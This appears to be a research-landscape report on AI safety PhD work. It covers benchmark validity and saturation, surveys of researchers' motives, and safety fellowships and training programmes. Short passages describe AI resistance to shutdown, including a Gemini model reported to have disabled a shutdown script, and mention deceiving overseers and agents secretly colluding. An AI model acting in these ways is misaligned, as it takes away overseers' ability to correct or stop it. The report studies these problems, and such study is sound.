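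Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low or negative correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, either. WMDP gives its highest scores to models with no knowledge of biology, so it is useful mainly for testing whether someone can remove dangerous knowledge from a model and leave the rest intact. Several of the researchers also helped to build WMDP, MACHIAVELLI and HarmBench, which come out well in their analysis.

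The paper's broader claim, that alignment theory is a "counterproductive" guide for machine learning safety research, goes well beyond this evidence. A correlation between test scores can show that a test is poor, but not that the problem it was meant to measure isn't real. No benchmark in the study covered the shutdown problem.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did a larger study of 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. They checked whether benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing ranked the models similarly, and the safety benchmarks often didn't. A student could therefore report that a method reduces bias on one benchmark and find no improvement on another.

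They also tested pairs of benchmarks question by question. One statistical model assumed that each AI system had a single underlying ability for both benchmarks, and a second assumed a separate ability for each. If the second model predicts the held-out answers much better, the two benchmarks are probably measuring different things. They could both be valid, since "bias" covers several things that someone might reasonably want to measure separately.

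Some benchmarks seem to be mislabelled. Models' accuracy scores on BBQ, a set of questions about stereotypes, track their scores on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their scores on other bias benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy was often the only measure of bias in companies' recent model releases. Ren and colleagues had already criticised Google DeepMind for using part of BBQ as a safety measure, although BBQ's creators had presented that part as a comparison for the real test. Benchmark authors receive the same citation whether or not people use their work properly.

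Other reviews have found similar problems. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, examined 210 safety benchmarks and recommended borrowing engineering methods for estimating how likely a failure is and how much harm it would do. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences and produced a checklist for showing that a test measures what its authors intend.

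### How quickly benchmarks wear out

Benchmarks stop being useful when the best models all get about the same score. Akhtar and colleagues measured this for 60 language-model benchmarks by comparing the gap between the best model and the fifth-best with the gap that chance alone could produce:

saturation = exp(−(gap / standard error of the gap)²)

A saturation value near 1 means that a benchmark can't separate the top models. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (0.7 or above). The share was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but the trend with age was weak.

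The exact numbers depend on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error. They made the unusual choice to replace the number of questions with its square root, so that very large benchmarks wouldn't dominate. If the top model scores 90% on an 817-question test and the fifth scores 86%, their method gives a saturation of 0.80, which counts as high. Using all 817 questions gives 0.002, which counts as very low. When the researchers tried this alternative, the ranking of the benchmarks barely changed, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category. The finding that some benchmarks saturate faster than others is therefore more reliable than the finding that half of them are saturated.

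Larger benchmarks and those written by experts held up better. Keeping the questions secret didn't seem to help, although only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions.

A benchmark that a student publishes in the second year of a PhD could easily be saturated, meaning it can no longer separate the best models, before the student graduates. This may do little harm to the student's career, since Akhtar and colleagues found no significant link between a benchmark's saturation and its citations after accounting for the benchmark's age.

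### When a benchmark is worth building

A widely cited benchmark is also useful for safety when the easiest way to score better on it is to make the model safer. A benchmark for the fine-tuning problem could meet this condition if it used the same training data for every model. It would also need harmless requests as well as dangerous ones, or a model could get full marks by refusing everything. Many groups could run it on open models, and a developer who improved the score would have solved part of a real problem.

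When scores on a safety benchmark rise with every new model anyway, companies like to report them and the student gets the citations, but safety researchers learn little. The student can check for this with little extra work. They will already have run about 20 models for the paper, so they can look up those models' scores on ordinary capability tests and calculate the correlation, as Ren and colleagues recommend. They can also run one or two existing benchmarks on the same subject to see whether the rankings agree. It is much better to discover a problem after writing 100 questions than after writing 800.

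The monitoring problem is harder to turn into a benchmark because students lack the necessary access. A test built on open models could still be useful if a lab ran it internally, though the student might never learn the results.

A benchmark for the shutdown problem could count how often models interfere with attempts to turn them off. It would be easy to explain and would probably attract attention. But developers might reach a perfect score just by making the instructions clearer, as Google DeepMind's researchers did with Gemini, without solving the underlying problem.

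## What researchers say about why they do or do not work on safety

Students who work on safety can end up with fewer papers, less funding or fewer job offers, but this may not be why most researchers avoid it. Some don't believe AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. Others believe it but can't think of a project, lack the skills or a supervisor, or dislike the people who work on safety. The reason matters to anyone trying to help, because money can make up for career setbacks but won't persuade someone who thinks the risk is science fiction.

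No one seems to have surveyed machine learning PhD students in 2025 or 2026 to find out directly why they do or don't work on safety. The closest evidence is a set of 2022 interviews, a 2025 survey of beliefs about AI risk, and a 2026 study of people already working in AI safety and ethics.

### Gates's interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoc at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 were chosen at random from 2021 NeurIPS and ICML submissions, and the other five came from recommendations. PhD students were the largest group, at 38, and the sample also included 8 postdocs and 10 assistant professors. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (Gates, 2022) describes how Gates contacted 11 of the researchers by cold email, paid them, and interviewed them on Zoom for 40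 to 60 minutes.

Gates asked when, if ever, AI would be able to do all current human jobs, and then presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Gates's example was an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone, an instruction nobody knows how to express mathematically. The second was an informal version of the shutdown problem, in which a system pursuing a goal has a reason to stop people from turning it off.

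Three-quarters of the researchers thought such AI would arrive eventually. For each argument, 55 of the 97 agreed with it at some point in the conversation. People who rejected the first argument often said that developers would solve these problems in the normal course of their work, or that testing would catch them. People who rejected the second said that nobody would design a system's goal that way, or that human oversight would prevent any trouble.

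Gates also asked some of the researchers whether they would work on alignment, and 55 answered. Thirteen were potentially interested, and three were already doing it. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to know more about the problem, or to have a more specific research question or some incentive, and of these only the incentive is plainly a career reason.

Some of the people who weren't interested said the problem wasn't theirs to solve, because they had other research priorities, interests, skills or positions. Some wanted to see examples of these dangers in current systems first. Others felt they weren't at the forefront of this kind of research and would be a poor fit.

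Thirteen out of 55 is 24%, which probably overstates interest across the whole sample. Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments or thought advanced AI would never arrive, because the question would have frustrated them. No answer is recorded for 68% of those who rejected the first argument, compared with 33% of those who accepted it. If everyone without an answer would have said no, the share interested would be 13%. The answers were also sorted roughly, since one person did most of the sorting and nobody checked all of it.

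### What predicted interest

Gates later looked for predictors of interest in alignment research and found that accepting the first argument was not one. Among the 50 people with an answer to both questions, 32% of those who accepted the argument were interested in alignment or already working on it, compared with 31% of those who rejected it. The second figure comes from only about 13 people, whom Gates had chosen to ask despite their scepticism. The first figure is more informative, because it means that about two-thirds of those who agreed there was a danger still didn't want to work on it, so disbelief can't be the only obstacle.

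People who expected advanced AI sooner were generally more interested in working on alignment, and none of the few respondents who thought it would never arrive wanted to do so. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people), and so were more-cited researchers. Neither age nor working in a university rather than a company made much difference. Gates compared many pairs of variables without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of these patterns may be due to chance.

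Gates came to think that the question about doing alignment research hadn't measured sympathy with the arguments. Researchers may have understood it to be about whether they were free to take on an alignment project close to their existing work. A PhD student could find the arguments convincing and still say no because their grant closely specified their work.

About five months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Just over half said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said they had done something new at work because of it. None of those 12 had said in the interview that they were interested in alignment research.

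None of the eleven interested people who replied had acted, but this could be a coincidence. If each had the same 15% chance of acting as everyone else, the probability that none of them would act is 0.85¹¹, or about 17%. Still, the result gives no reason to think that people who express an interest are more likely to act.

### How the field has changed since

The interviews took place more than eight months before the release of ChatGPT, and only 41% of the researchers had heard of AI alignment. In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn (2022) drew on conversations during a master's degree and a PhD, and thought academics were already becoming more open to the subject. Safety is now much better regarded in computing departments.

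Some of the objections are also weaker now. A researcher who wanted examples from current systems could look at the Gemini model that sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. Someone who wanted a specific question could start with the fine-tuning problem. The interviews are still useful for the kinds of reasons people gave, but the proportions of people giving each reason are out of date.

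### Familiarity and disbelief

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed about 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of those contacted were NeurIPS authors, but they also included about 100 machine learning PhD students and the participants in a Cambridge safety fellowship, where Field was doing the research. About two-thirds of respondents were academics. They rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety:

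| Idea | Meaning | Knew it well or fairly well | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment problem | Making AI reliably pursue human values and interests | 47% | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Supervising AI that is more capable than people | 23% | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | AI systems with different goals tending to want the same things, such as self-preservation | 21% | 63% |
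| Coherent extrapolated volition | Designing AI to do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed | 8% | 77% |

The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share of researchers who had heard of instrumental convergence, but that figure is the share who knew the idea at least fairly well. More than 40% were just as unfamiliar with empirical risk minimisation or with Markov random fields, two established machine learning ideas outside safety, so some of the ignorance about safety comes from ordinary specialisation.

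Respondents' beliefs about the risk were less divided than the public debate suggests, but they were also less consistent. Most respondents (77%) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% thought these risks were generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least 20% agreed with both statements. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

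Of the respondents, 42% thought AI that surpasses the best human scientists was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 35% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Someone who holds the second belief has little reason to spend a PhD on the shutdown problem, even with secure funding.

Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Among people who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others. People who knew about instrumental convergence were also less likely to think the risks overstated, but this relationship was weaker, with a correlation of −0.23 that accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The cause could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety.

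The survey included a small experiment on this, in which each person read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three warned about the dangers of AI or other technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI. Opinions hardly changed. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect. A short extract is also a weak substitute for knowing the field. Still, the result suggests that sending sceptical researchers an essay won't achieve much.

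About 90% of the people Field contacted didn't respond, and those already interested in safety were probably more likely to reply. The results for safety researchers are especially uncertain, because their average scores appear to be based on only seven people.

For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, to see whether the public debate reflects their opinions. But if Gates's results still hold, surveys of what researchers believe are a poor guide to what they will choose to work on.

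### Barriers for people already in the field

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, asked more directly about obstacles. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, most of them recruited through a conference on the subject, and interviewed 17. About 71% worked in academia, and 68% had a PhD or were studying for one.

The study is about one kind of research, which uses human participants to find out how AI affects people. An example would be an experiment on whether a chatbot can manipulate its users. This work has something in common with the shutdown problem, since it is slow and many technical researchers don't value it highly. Participants rated how much each barrier had affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal):

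| Barrier | Everyone | Technical researchers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lack of time | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Lack of funding | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Lack of participants | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| Effect on publications | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Effect on career | 0.9 | 0.8 |

Career concerns matter more than they first appear to, because a shortage of time is partly a career problem. Researchers lack time for one project when they need to finish others. One interviewee described a colleague who was running a large study with human participants and wanted to go back to building benchmarks. A benchmark takes a few months, "and then it's done". The same interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs less than $1,000. Another interviewee lost a grant and had to give up a study of how people interact with AI, which would have cost about $300,000.

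The survey also missed the people most likely to say that working on AI safety or ethics had seriously harmed their careers. Everyone surveyed had found a way to do this work, and a student who gave it up to get a job wouldn't have been at the conference.

Averages can also hide serious problems for a few people. If a quarter of participants rated the effect on their career at 3 out of 4 and the rest averaged about 0.24, the overall average would still be 0.93. Some of the interviews suggest such a split. One PhD student said their advisor just wanted to improve benchmark scores and achieve human-level AI. The student planned to "shoehorn in the things that I think are important" while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. Another student, in a very theoretical group, avoided human studies because she thought colleagues would take her less seriously as a woman if she did them.

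Researchers who use AI to tackle social problems describe similar pressures. One interviewee in *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (2025) describes "a true blocking factor": a PhD student on such a project may spend months on engineering with no clear route to a paper, while other students publish three papers a year.

### Which reasons have evidence behind them

The reasons people give fall into roughly five groups. A common reason may have little effect on what people work on, so the table shows how common each reason is separately from its effect.

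| Reason | Is it common? | Does it change what people work on? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disbelief in the risk | Yes, among a large minority of researchers | Probably, but most believers in Gates's interviews also said no |
| No tractable question | Fairly, at least in 2022 | Plausibly, though nobody seems to have tested it |
| Lack of skills or mentors | Fairly | Probably, since safety has few experienced supervisors |
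| Career cost | Rarely the main reason given, but severe for some | Probably, especially for slow problems |
| Dislike of the safety community | Unknown | Unknown |

Lack of a tractable question may be the easiest obstacle to remove. Gates concluded that researchers respond better to concrete projects near their own subject than to general philosophical arguments. *How to get more academics enthusiastic about doing AI safety*, a forum post, argues that academics choose work that is doable, important, interesting, publishable and fundable, and that importance and interest are the smallest obstacles for safety. Of the other three conditions, doability is practical, while publishability and funding depend on career rewards. The post adds that technical safety papers don't seem to have trouble getting into conferences, so it focuses less on reviewers' hostility than on getting academics interested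 enough to begin.

People who lack research skills often lack mentors too, because researchers learn mostly by working with someone more experienced. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* includes a survey in which 61 people connected with an introductory safety course described their next steps. The vast majority planned to look for a job, an internship or a fellowship, and many mentioned starting or finishing a PhD or another degree. Only two said they would seek funding. The respondents seem to have been more interested in finding a place to learn than in getting money to work alone.

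The evidence that people avoid safety work because they dislike the safety community is mostly anecdotal. Academics have compared the community's manner to religious recruitment, and the distrust may be mutual. One of Bo and colleagues' interviewees thought safety researchers were probably prejudiced against traditional academia, because much of the research they admire comes from elsewhere. No survey seems to have counted how many students this puts off.

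Disbelief in the risk and the lack of a suitable project probably keep more machine learning researchers out of safety work than career concerns do. Students already motivated by safety may be different. They believe in the risk, and many have an idea they would like to pursue, so their remaining obstacles are mostly supervision, money and the effect on their careers. A survey of all researchers will therefore understate how much career concerns matter to the students most likely to do this work.

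### Why stated reasons can mislead

Some researchers who told Gates they might be interested may have been being polite. It was an easy thing to say to someone who was friendly, knew the subject, was paying at least some of them, and had just spent most of an hour explaining why AI might be dangerous. Gates thinks the relationship between interviewer and interviewee substantially affects how open people are to the ideas, regardless of the arguments.

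Researchers may also give one reason when they have another. A researcher who asks for a more specific question may want one that will lead to a paper. A student who says that safety isn't their area may have worked out that changing subject would set them back a year. Some of this may be unconscious, since people tend to become interested in what they are good at and get rewarded for. After five years of publishing on computer vision, a researcher can honestly say they find vision more interesting than safety, even though career incentives led them to it.

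Researchers can also be biased towards overstating career pressures, because blaming the job market is more comfortable than admitting to a lack of interest. A student who says they would work on safety if it weren't for their career may find another reason not to once they have a permanent job.

People who fear for their careers may not want to say so under their own names. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of ethics in computer science students' job searches, thanks a student who helped with the research but asked to remain anonymous, fearing that work seen as political could harm their career.

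Researchers could get around some of these problems by asking students to make choices instead of explaining them. Myers and Tham did something similar when they offered professors hypothetical grants of different sizes and lengths. A survey for PhD students could offer pairs of hypothetical projects and randomly vary each one's importance for safety, its chance of leading to a paper at a top ML conference, and the advisor's enthusiasm. If students choose the safety project much more often when its chance of acceptance rises from 20% to 40%, career prospects matter to them, whatever reasons they would have given. Students might choose differently in real life, but the survey would at least separate reasons that people mix together in conversation.

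### What people's choices add

The roughly twentyfold rise in MATS applications over three years is good evidence that interest in safety work is no longer scarce, but weaker evidence of how much people would give up to do it. Applying takes little time compared with a research project, and a student can spend three months in a training programme without abandoning a thesis. Some applicants may mainly want a way into a frontier lab.

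*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) counted AI safety papers at the top ML conferences and the main language processing conferences. There were about 600 in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025. But the conferences also grew quickly, so safety's share of papers rose only from about 9% to 12%. If the share had stayed at 9%, there would still have been about 1,500 safety papers in 2025, so most of the increase came from growth in the conferences and the rest from a shift towards safety.

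The topics changed more than the total. *Whose Safety?* (2026) sorted safety papers from 2020 to 2025 by subject:

| Subject | Share of safety papers, 2020 | Share, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interpretability and understanding models | 55.9% | 32.5% |
| Robustness, defences, limits on capabilities, and threat modelling | 18% | 60% |
| Agent foundations | 17.6% | 0.6% |

Agent foundations, the most theoretical of these subjects, studies how goal-directed systems behave in general, and the shutdown problem fits most naturally within it. Its share of papers fell sharply, but the amount of theoretical work at these conferences may have barely changed while nearly all the newcomers chose other subjects. The 2020 figures would fit a total of only 34 papers, six of them on agent foundations, and six papers would also be 0.6% of 1,000.

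Career incentives would produce this pattern, since work on attacks and defences fits the length of a PhD much better than work on the shutdown problem. But *Whose Safety?* links the change to the arrival of large language models and chatbots, which gave researchers many new problems that needed attention. Both explanations are probably partly right, and some theorists may also publish on forums that the count leaves out.

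Counting papers can't separate these explanations, and it would misclassify students like the one who disguised their interests as an ordinary AI thesis. Better evidence would come from following the same people as safety work becomes more or less harmful to their careers, for instance before and after they win their own funding.

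## Fellowships and grants meant to free students

Several funders try to remove these obstacles by giving safety-minded students pay, mentors or computing time. Each kind of support solves a different problem.

| Kind of support | What it mainly removes | What the student still needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PhD fellowship | Dependence on an advisor's grant | An advisor willing to supervise the topic |
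| Training programme | Lack of a safety mentor, for a few months | Supervision and pay for the rest of the degree |
| Computing grant | The cost of experiments | Access to frontier models |
| Small grant to an individual | Lack of pay during a gap or a change of subject | Someone to learn from |

A fellowship or grant can make it affordable to work on the shutdown problem, but it doesn't make the results easier to publish or change what universities require for graduation and what employers look for. A student at Florida State University with five years of guaranteed pay still has to get a first-author paper accepted. Departments hiring a professor will still compare that student with others who chose quicker problems.

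### The Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, has a PhD fellowship specifically for safety research, funded by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. According to FLI's *Technical PhD Fellowships*, fellows get tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension, and $40,000 a year to live on at universities in the US, UK and Canada. They also get $10,000 for research expenses such as travel and computing. Five years covers most of a typical US computing PhD.

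The money is for research on "AI existential safety". FLI defines an existential catastrophe as one that permanently and drastically limits humanity's potential, for instance by causing extinction. Projects can analyse how AI might cause such a catastrophe and what research would help, or do technical work that could, if successful, help reduce the risk to an extremely low level. FLI's examples include giving AI systems goals that don't reward deceiving their overseers or amassing resources, and developing formal theories of advanced AI.

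Work on preventing self-driving car crashes or making AI systems more competent in general doesn't automatically qualify. A student who wants to do either has to show that it is part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk.

The shutdown problem is probably the easiest of the three safety problems to justify under these criteria, although it is the hardest to justify to a hiring committee. The monitoring problem also fits well. An applicant working on the fine-tuning problem would also have to explain how weaker refusals could lead to an existential catastrophe. FLI seems fairly lenient about this, since it lists a 2025 workshop paper on how fine-tuning affects safeguards among the fellowship's results.

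Fellows still need an advisor. In earlier rounds, FLI required the advisor to confirm they would support the student's safety research. In 2023 it also invited short-listed applicants to a session on research groups that would be "good homes" for this work, according to *AI Existential Safety Fellowships*. An advisor's promise may not mean much, because a professor who makes it gets a fully funded student. Applicants in those rounds also had to give a technical specification of their research, which is straightforward for a fine-tuning experiment but much harder for the shutdown problem.

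FLI has a similar fellowship for postdocs, with a stipend of $80,000 a year. In the first round, almost 100 people applied for the PhD and postdoc fellowships, and a panel of 25 academics chose eight PhD students and one postdoc (Jones, 2022, *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*). FLI lists only three PhD fellows for 2023 and two each for 2024 and 2025, which brings the PhD total to 15.

FLI did not accept applications for either fellowship in fall 2026. It says it is taking time to "reflect on the program and reassess its direction" and has given no date for reopening applications. Someone now applying for a PhD that starts in 2027 cannot count on either fellowship for funding.

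### The pledge to donate half of one's pay

FLI requires each fellow to make a pledge about future jobs. Fellows confirm that they know FLI considers it harmful to humanity for them to join, even on the safety team, any company that is racing to build AI at or above human level and is not pushing for strong, binding regulation. They don't have to agree. But a fellow who takes a job at one of these companies within two years of completing the fellowship must donate half of their gross pay each month, including half of any bonuses and stock options, to a charity chosen jointly with FLI. The pledge names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

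Jones's description of the terms in 2022 doesn't mention a pledge, so FLI may have added it later.

The wording gives no end date for the donations. Taking a lab job within the two years triggers the pledge, and the fellow might then owe half of their pay for as long as they stay. Suppose a lab offers $400,000 a year, and the alternative is a two-year postdoc at the median salary of $63,000 followed by the same lab job. If the donations stop after two years, the fellow earns more by joining the lab immediately. If they never stop, doing the postdoc first pays more for anyone who would stay at the lab beyond about three and a half years after graduating.

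Taxes could add to the cost. On the same $400,000, a fellow who could not deduct the donation and paid an average tax rate of 35% would keep $60,000. Anyone considering the fellowship should ask FLI how long the donations last and get tax advice.

FLI asks for the pledge because it wants a research community "free from financial conflicts of interest". A student who hopes for a large stock grant from a lab has a reason to avoid embarrassing it and to prefer topics its managers like. The pledge weakens that incentive during the PhD, when the student is choosing what to study. It also makes a charity worried about frontier labs less likely to end up paying to train their staff. Fellows can still join a lab, and half of a high salary may be plenty to live on. If they earned $342,000 or more, the half they kept would at least match a typical new assistant professor's full-year pay before tax.

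However, frontier labs employ many of the people who work on safety, and some problems are much easier to study there. A fellow who spends five years on the monitoring problem may need models that only a lab can provide. The pledge would then seriously hinder the work that the fellowship was meant to support. Students must also make the pledge years before they know which companies will be hiring, what those companies will be doing, or whether they themselves will still share FLI's view. Students with debts or families to support will find this harder to accept than students with savings.

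The pledge is a small sacrifice for a student who plans to become a professor or work for a government or non-profit. Someone who mainly wants to join a lab's safety team gives up enough by taking it that they have reason to look for other funding, even if it gives them less freedom during the PhD.

### Two earlier schemes

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, ran a PhD fellowship with similar pay and fewer restrictions on what students could study. The fellowship offered up to five years of tuition and fees, a $40,000 stipend and $10,000 a year for research expenses (Bergal, 2021, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*). Students who already had funding could also apply. The fellowship was for people interested in the long-term effects of AI, but open to "any research topic within AI" (UCSB GradPost, 2020, *The Open Phil AI Fellowship Now Accepting Applications*). Open Philanthropy gave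 fellows a "broad mandate" to work out which research would be most valuable.

The 2022 class had eleven students and cost about $1.84 million over five years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship*. Five of them also held Buterin fellowships, and the two funders split the cost of those five equally. One fellow used ideas from physics to study how neural networks learn, which might have been hard to justify under FLI's definition. Another was Adam Gleave, then in his fifth year at Berkeley. He later praised the freedom a PhD offers, but he had a kind of funding that few students get. In 2021, Open Philanthropy chose four fellows from 397 applicants.

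Open Philanthropy named a class of fellows every year from 2018 to 2022, with awards totaling about $8.7 million. It lists no class after 2022 and doesn't explain why the fellowship ended. It may have decided that its more general grants to individuals could serve the same purpose.

OpenAI offered a shorter, more generous scheme. *Superalignment Fast Grants* announced $10 million for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, in partnership with the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000, half as a stipend and half for computing and research costs. They didn't need experience in alignment.

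OpenAI hoped to pay the computing money directly to students, so that they, rather than their universities, would decide how to use it. A student with $75,000 for computing could run experiments their advisor had no budget for. In return, OpenAI asked for a short progress email every quarter and public results at the end. But one year of funding is too short to remove topic lock-in, because a student who changes subject may have to return to their advisor's grant before finishing the new project.

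OpenAI hoped to continue the fellowship if it went well, but no second round seems to have followed. The company later dissolved its superalignment team, according to a New Yorker investigation described in The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026).

### Long-term money available now

Coefficient Giving's programme for people entering or changing careers is the closest thing to a replacement for these fellowships. According to its *Career development and transition funding*, the programme pays for PhDs, postdocs and shorter periods of independent study. It is open to people in any country, has no deadline and aims to decide within six weeks. Applicants write a proposal and a personal statement of no more than 250 words each, and suggest their own budget.

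Coefficient wants to fund people for whom its money would make a difference. That includes PhD students whose existing funding restricts their research or requires them to teach, so a student whose research assistantship ties them to a topic can apply. Coefficient may turn down strong applicants who already have equivalent support, which could exclude students with unrestricted funding. Recipients must report other income, and Coefficient may change the grant in response.

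Safety funding can still come with a fixed topic. In 2026, the University of Cambridge advertised a PhD place, fully funded by Coefficient, to study whether language models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers. The place suits a student who already wants to work on that question but gives others little freedom.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on how AI systems and people can work together and avoid conflict, has a narrower PhD fellowship. In 2026 it chose 14 fellows from 240 applicants, according to its *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows*. All fellows get money for computing and conferences, but only those in the top 1% of applicants, probably two or three people, also get living expenses of up to $40,000 a year for up to three years. The previous year's terms were more generous, offering up to $40,000 a year plus tuition for the length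 of the PhD, as long as the student continued to work on cooperative AI. Applications for 2027 close on 20 December 2026, according to the foundation's *2027 Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship*.

Google and Google DeepMind support safety work through some of their student programmes but don't always label it as alignment, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026). Google's PhD fellowship is not specific to safety. Georgia Tech tells applicants that they can't hold a comparable award from another company but can accept government and non-profit funding. Most government fellowships for individual students aren't specific to safety either. One of the 2026 Cooperative AI fellows, for instance, already had a National Science Foundation fellowship for a PhD in statistics.

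### Training programmes

The Anthropic Fellows Program offers four months of full-time research with a mentor from the company. Anthropic pays fellows $3,850 a week and provides about $15,000 a month for computing. At roughly $2.50 an hour per processor, that would keep eight processors running continuously, far more than a basic fine-tuning experiment needs. Applicants don't need a PhD or any published papers.

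Anthropic says more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. Mentors propose projects, and fellows choose one and help shape it. All the projects are empirical and follow the company's research priorities, so the programme suits the fine-tuning problem much better than the search for a definition of shutdown behaviour.

MATS offers a wider range of subjects, including a theory track that could suit someone working on shutdown. Its winter 2027 programme lasts 12 weeks and pays participants $6,400 a month, with up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects. MATS also covers housing, meals and travel. The summer 2026 programme was its largest so far, with 120 participants and 100 mentors, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. More than 80% of participants get an extension of 6 to 12 months.

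OpenAI returned to funding outside researchers with a pilot that runs from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. It offers a stipend, computing support and mentors, and expects each participant to produce substantial output such as a paper, benchmark or dataset (OpenAI, 2026). Participants get credits for using OpenAI's models but no access to its internal systems. Anthropic's fellows also work mainly with open models and publicly available services. These programmes can therefore give a student working on the monitoring problem expert advice and plenty of computing, but probably not the models' private reasoning and the copies saved during training, which the student needs.

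A smaller option in the UK is the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, a paid ten-week programme on catastrophic risks from AI.

| Scheme | Length | Pay and research money | Numbers | Main conditions | Status, December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buterin PhD Fellowship | 5 years, extendable | Tuition; $40,000 a year; $10,000 fund | 15 PhD fellows since 2022 | Existential safety research; donation pledge | Paused |
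| Open Phil AI Fellowship | Up to 5 years, renewable | Tuition; $40,000 a year; $10,000 a year for research | 11 in 2022 | Interest in AI's long-term effects | No class since 2022 |
| OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship | 1 year | $75,000 stipend; $75,000 for research | Not announced | Make results public | Ended |
| Coefficient Giving career funding | Varies | Applicant proposes a budget | No fixed number | Other funding missing or restrictive | Open |
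| Cooperative AI PhD Fellowship | Up to 3 years of living costs for a few | Research budgets; up to $40,000 a year for a few | 14 in 2026 | Cooperative AI research | Open until 20 December |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | 4 months | $3,850 a week; about $15,000 a month for computing | Over 200 since early 2025 | Full time; right to work in the US, UK or Canada | January round closed; rolling applications |
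| MATS, summer 2027 | 12 weeks, often extended | $19,200; $24,000 for computing; housing | 120 in summer 2026 | Mostly in person | Opens 17 December |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | About 5 months | Monthly stipend; computing support | Not announced | Substantial research output | Under way |
| Cambridge ERA:AI, winter 2027 | 10 weeks | Paid | Not announced | In person in Cambridge | Closed |

### Fitting a training programme into a PhD

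US students can most easily do a training programme in the summer, in place of an internship. MATS's next summer programme runs from 1 June to 20 August, which avoids most teaching and coursework. Many US departments quote stipends for nine months, so the programme may also fill a gap in income.

Other dates are harder to manage. The winter MATS programme overlaps with most of the spring term. Anthropic's four-month programme is longer than most summer breaks, and the company expects a 40-hour week. A research assistant can't normally spend that time on an outside project while being paid from the advisor's grant, and a teaching assistant may need someone else to teach their classes. The student may have to take a leave of absence, which can affect tuition support, health insurance and visa status. A student on leave could also lose their Google PhD fellowship, because Google requires them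 to stay enrolled full time.

Students on temporary visas face another obstacle. Anthropic does not sponsor visas for its fellows, so they need their own permission to work full time. MATS will arrange a J-1 exchange visa for people who need one, but a student already in the US on another visa should ask their university before switching.

The money makes up for some of this trouble. Anthropic's stipend is worth about $16,700 a month, more than five times what a typical research assistant in computing earns. The student's advisor may still object to losing four months of work on a project with its own deadlines. An advisor is more likely to agree if the student can use the new project in their thesis, but a student on a closely specified grant may not be able to.

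Students also need to plan for extensions, because six to twelve months is a large part of a PhD and both an advisor and a MATS mentor would expect results. MATS's *Summer 2025* program allowed remote extensions, so a student could return to their university while continuing the project.

Some students manage to combine the two. Aashiq Muhamed, a PhD student in machine learning at Carnegie Mellon, has taken part in MATS twice and won a 2026 Cooperative AI fellowship. His fellowship project is on detecting when AI agents secretly work together.

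### A buffer or another selection round

A training programme relieves deadline pressure if it leads to a paper faster than the student could have produced one alone. In the paper-count model, a student with time for four one-year projects has a 58% chance of three accepted papers. If a four-month programme replaces one project and produces no paper, the chance falls to 28%. If the programme produces a first-author paper with the usual odds of acceptance, the chance stays at 58%.

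The programme also leaves eight of those twelve months free. If the student uses them for a six-month project, the chance rises to 78%, though part of that gain comes from replacing a slow project with a quick one. For a student whose projects all take six months, the chance falls only from 98% to 95% if the programme produces nothing.

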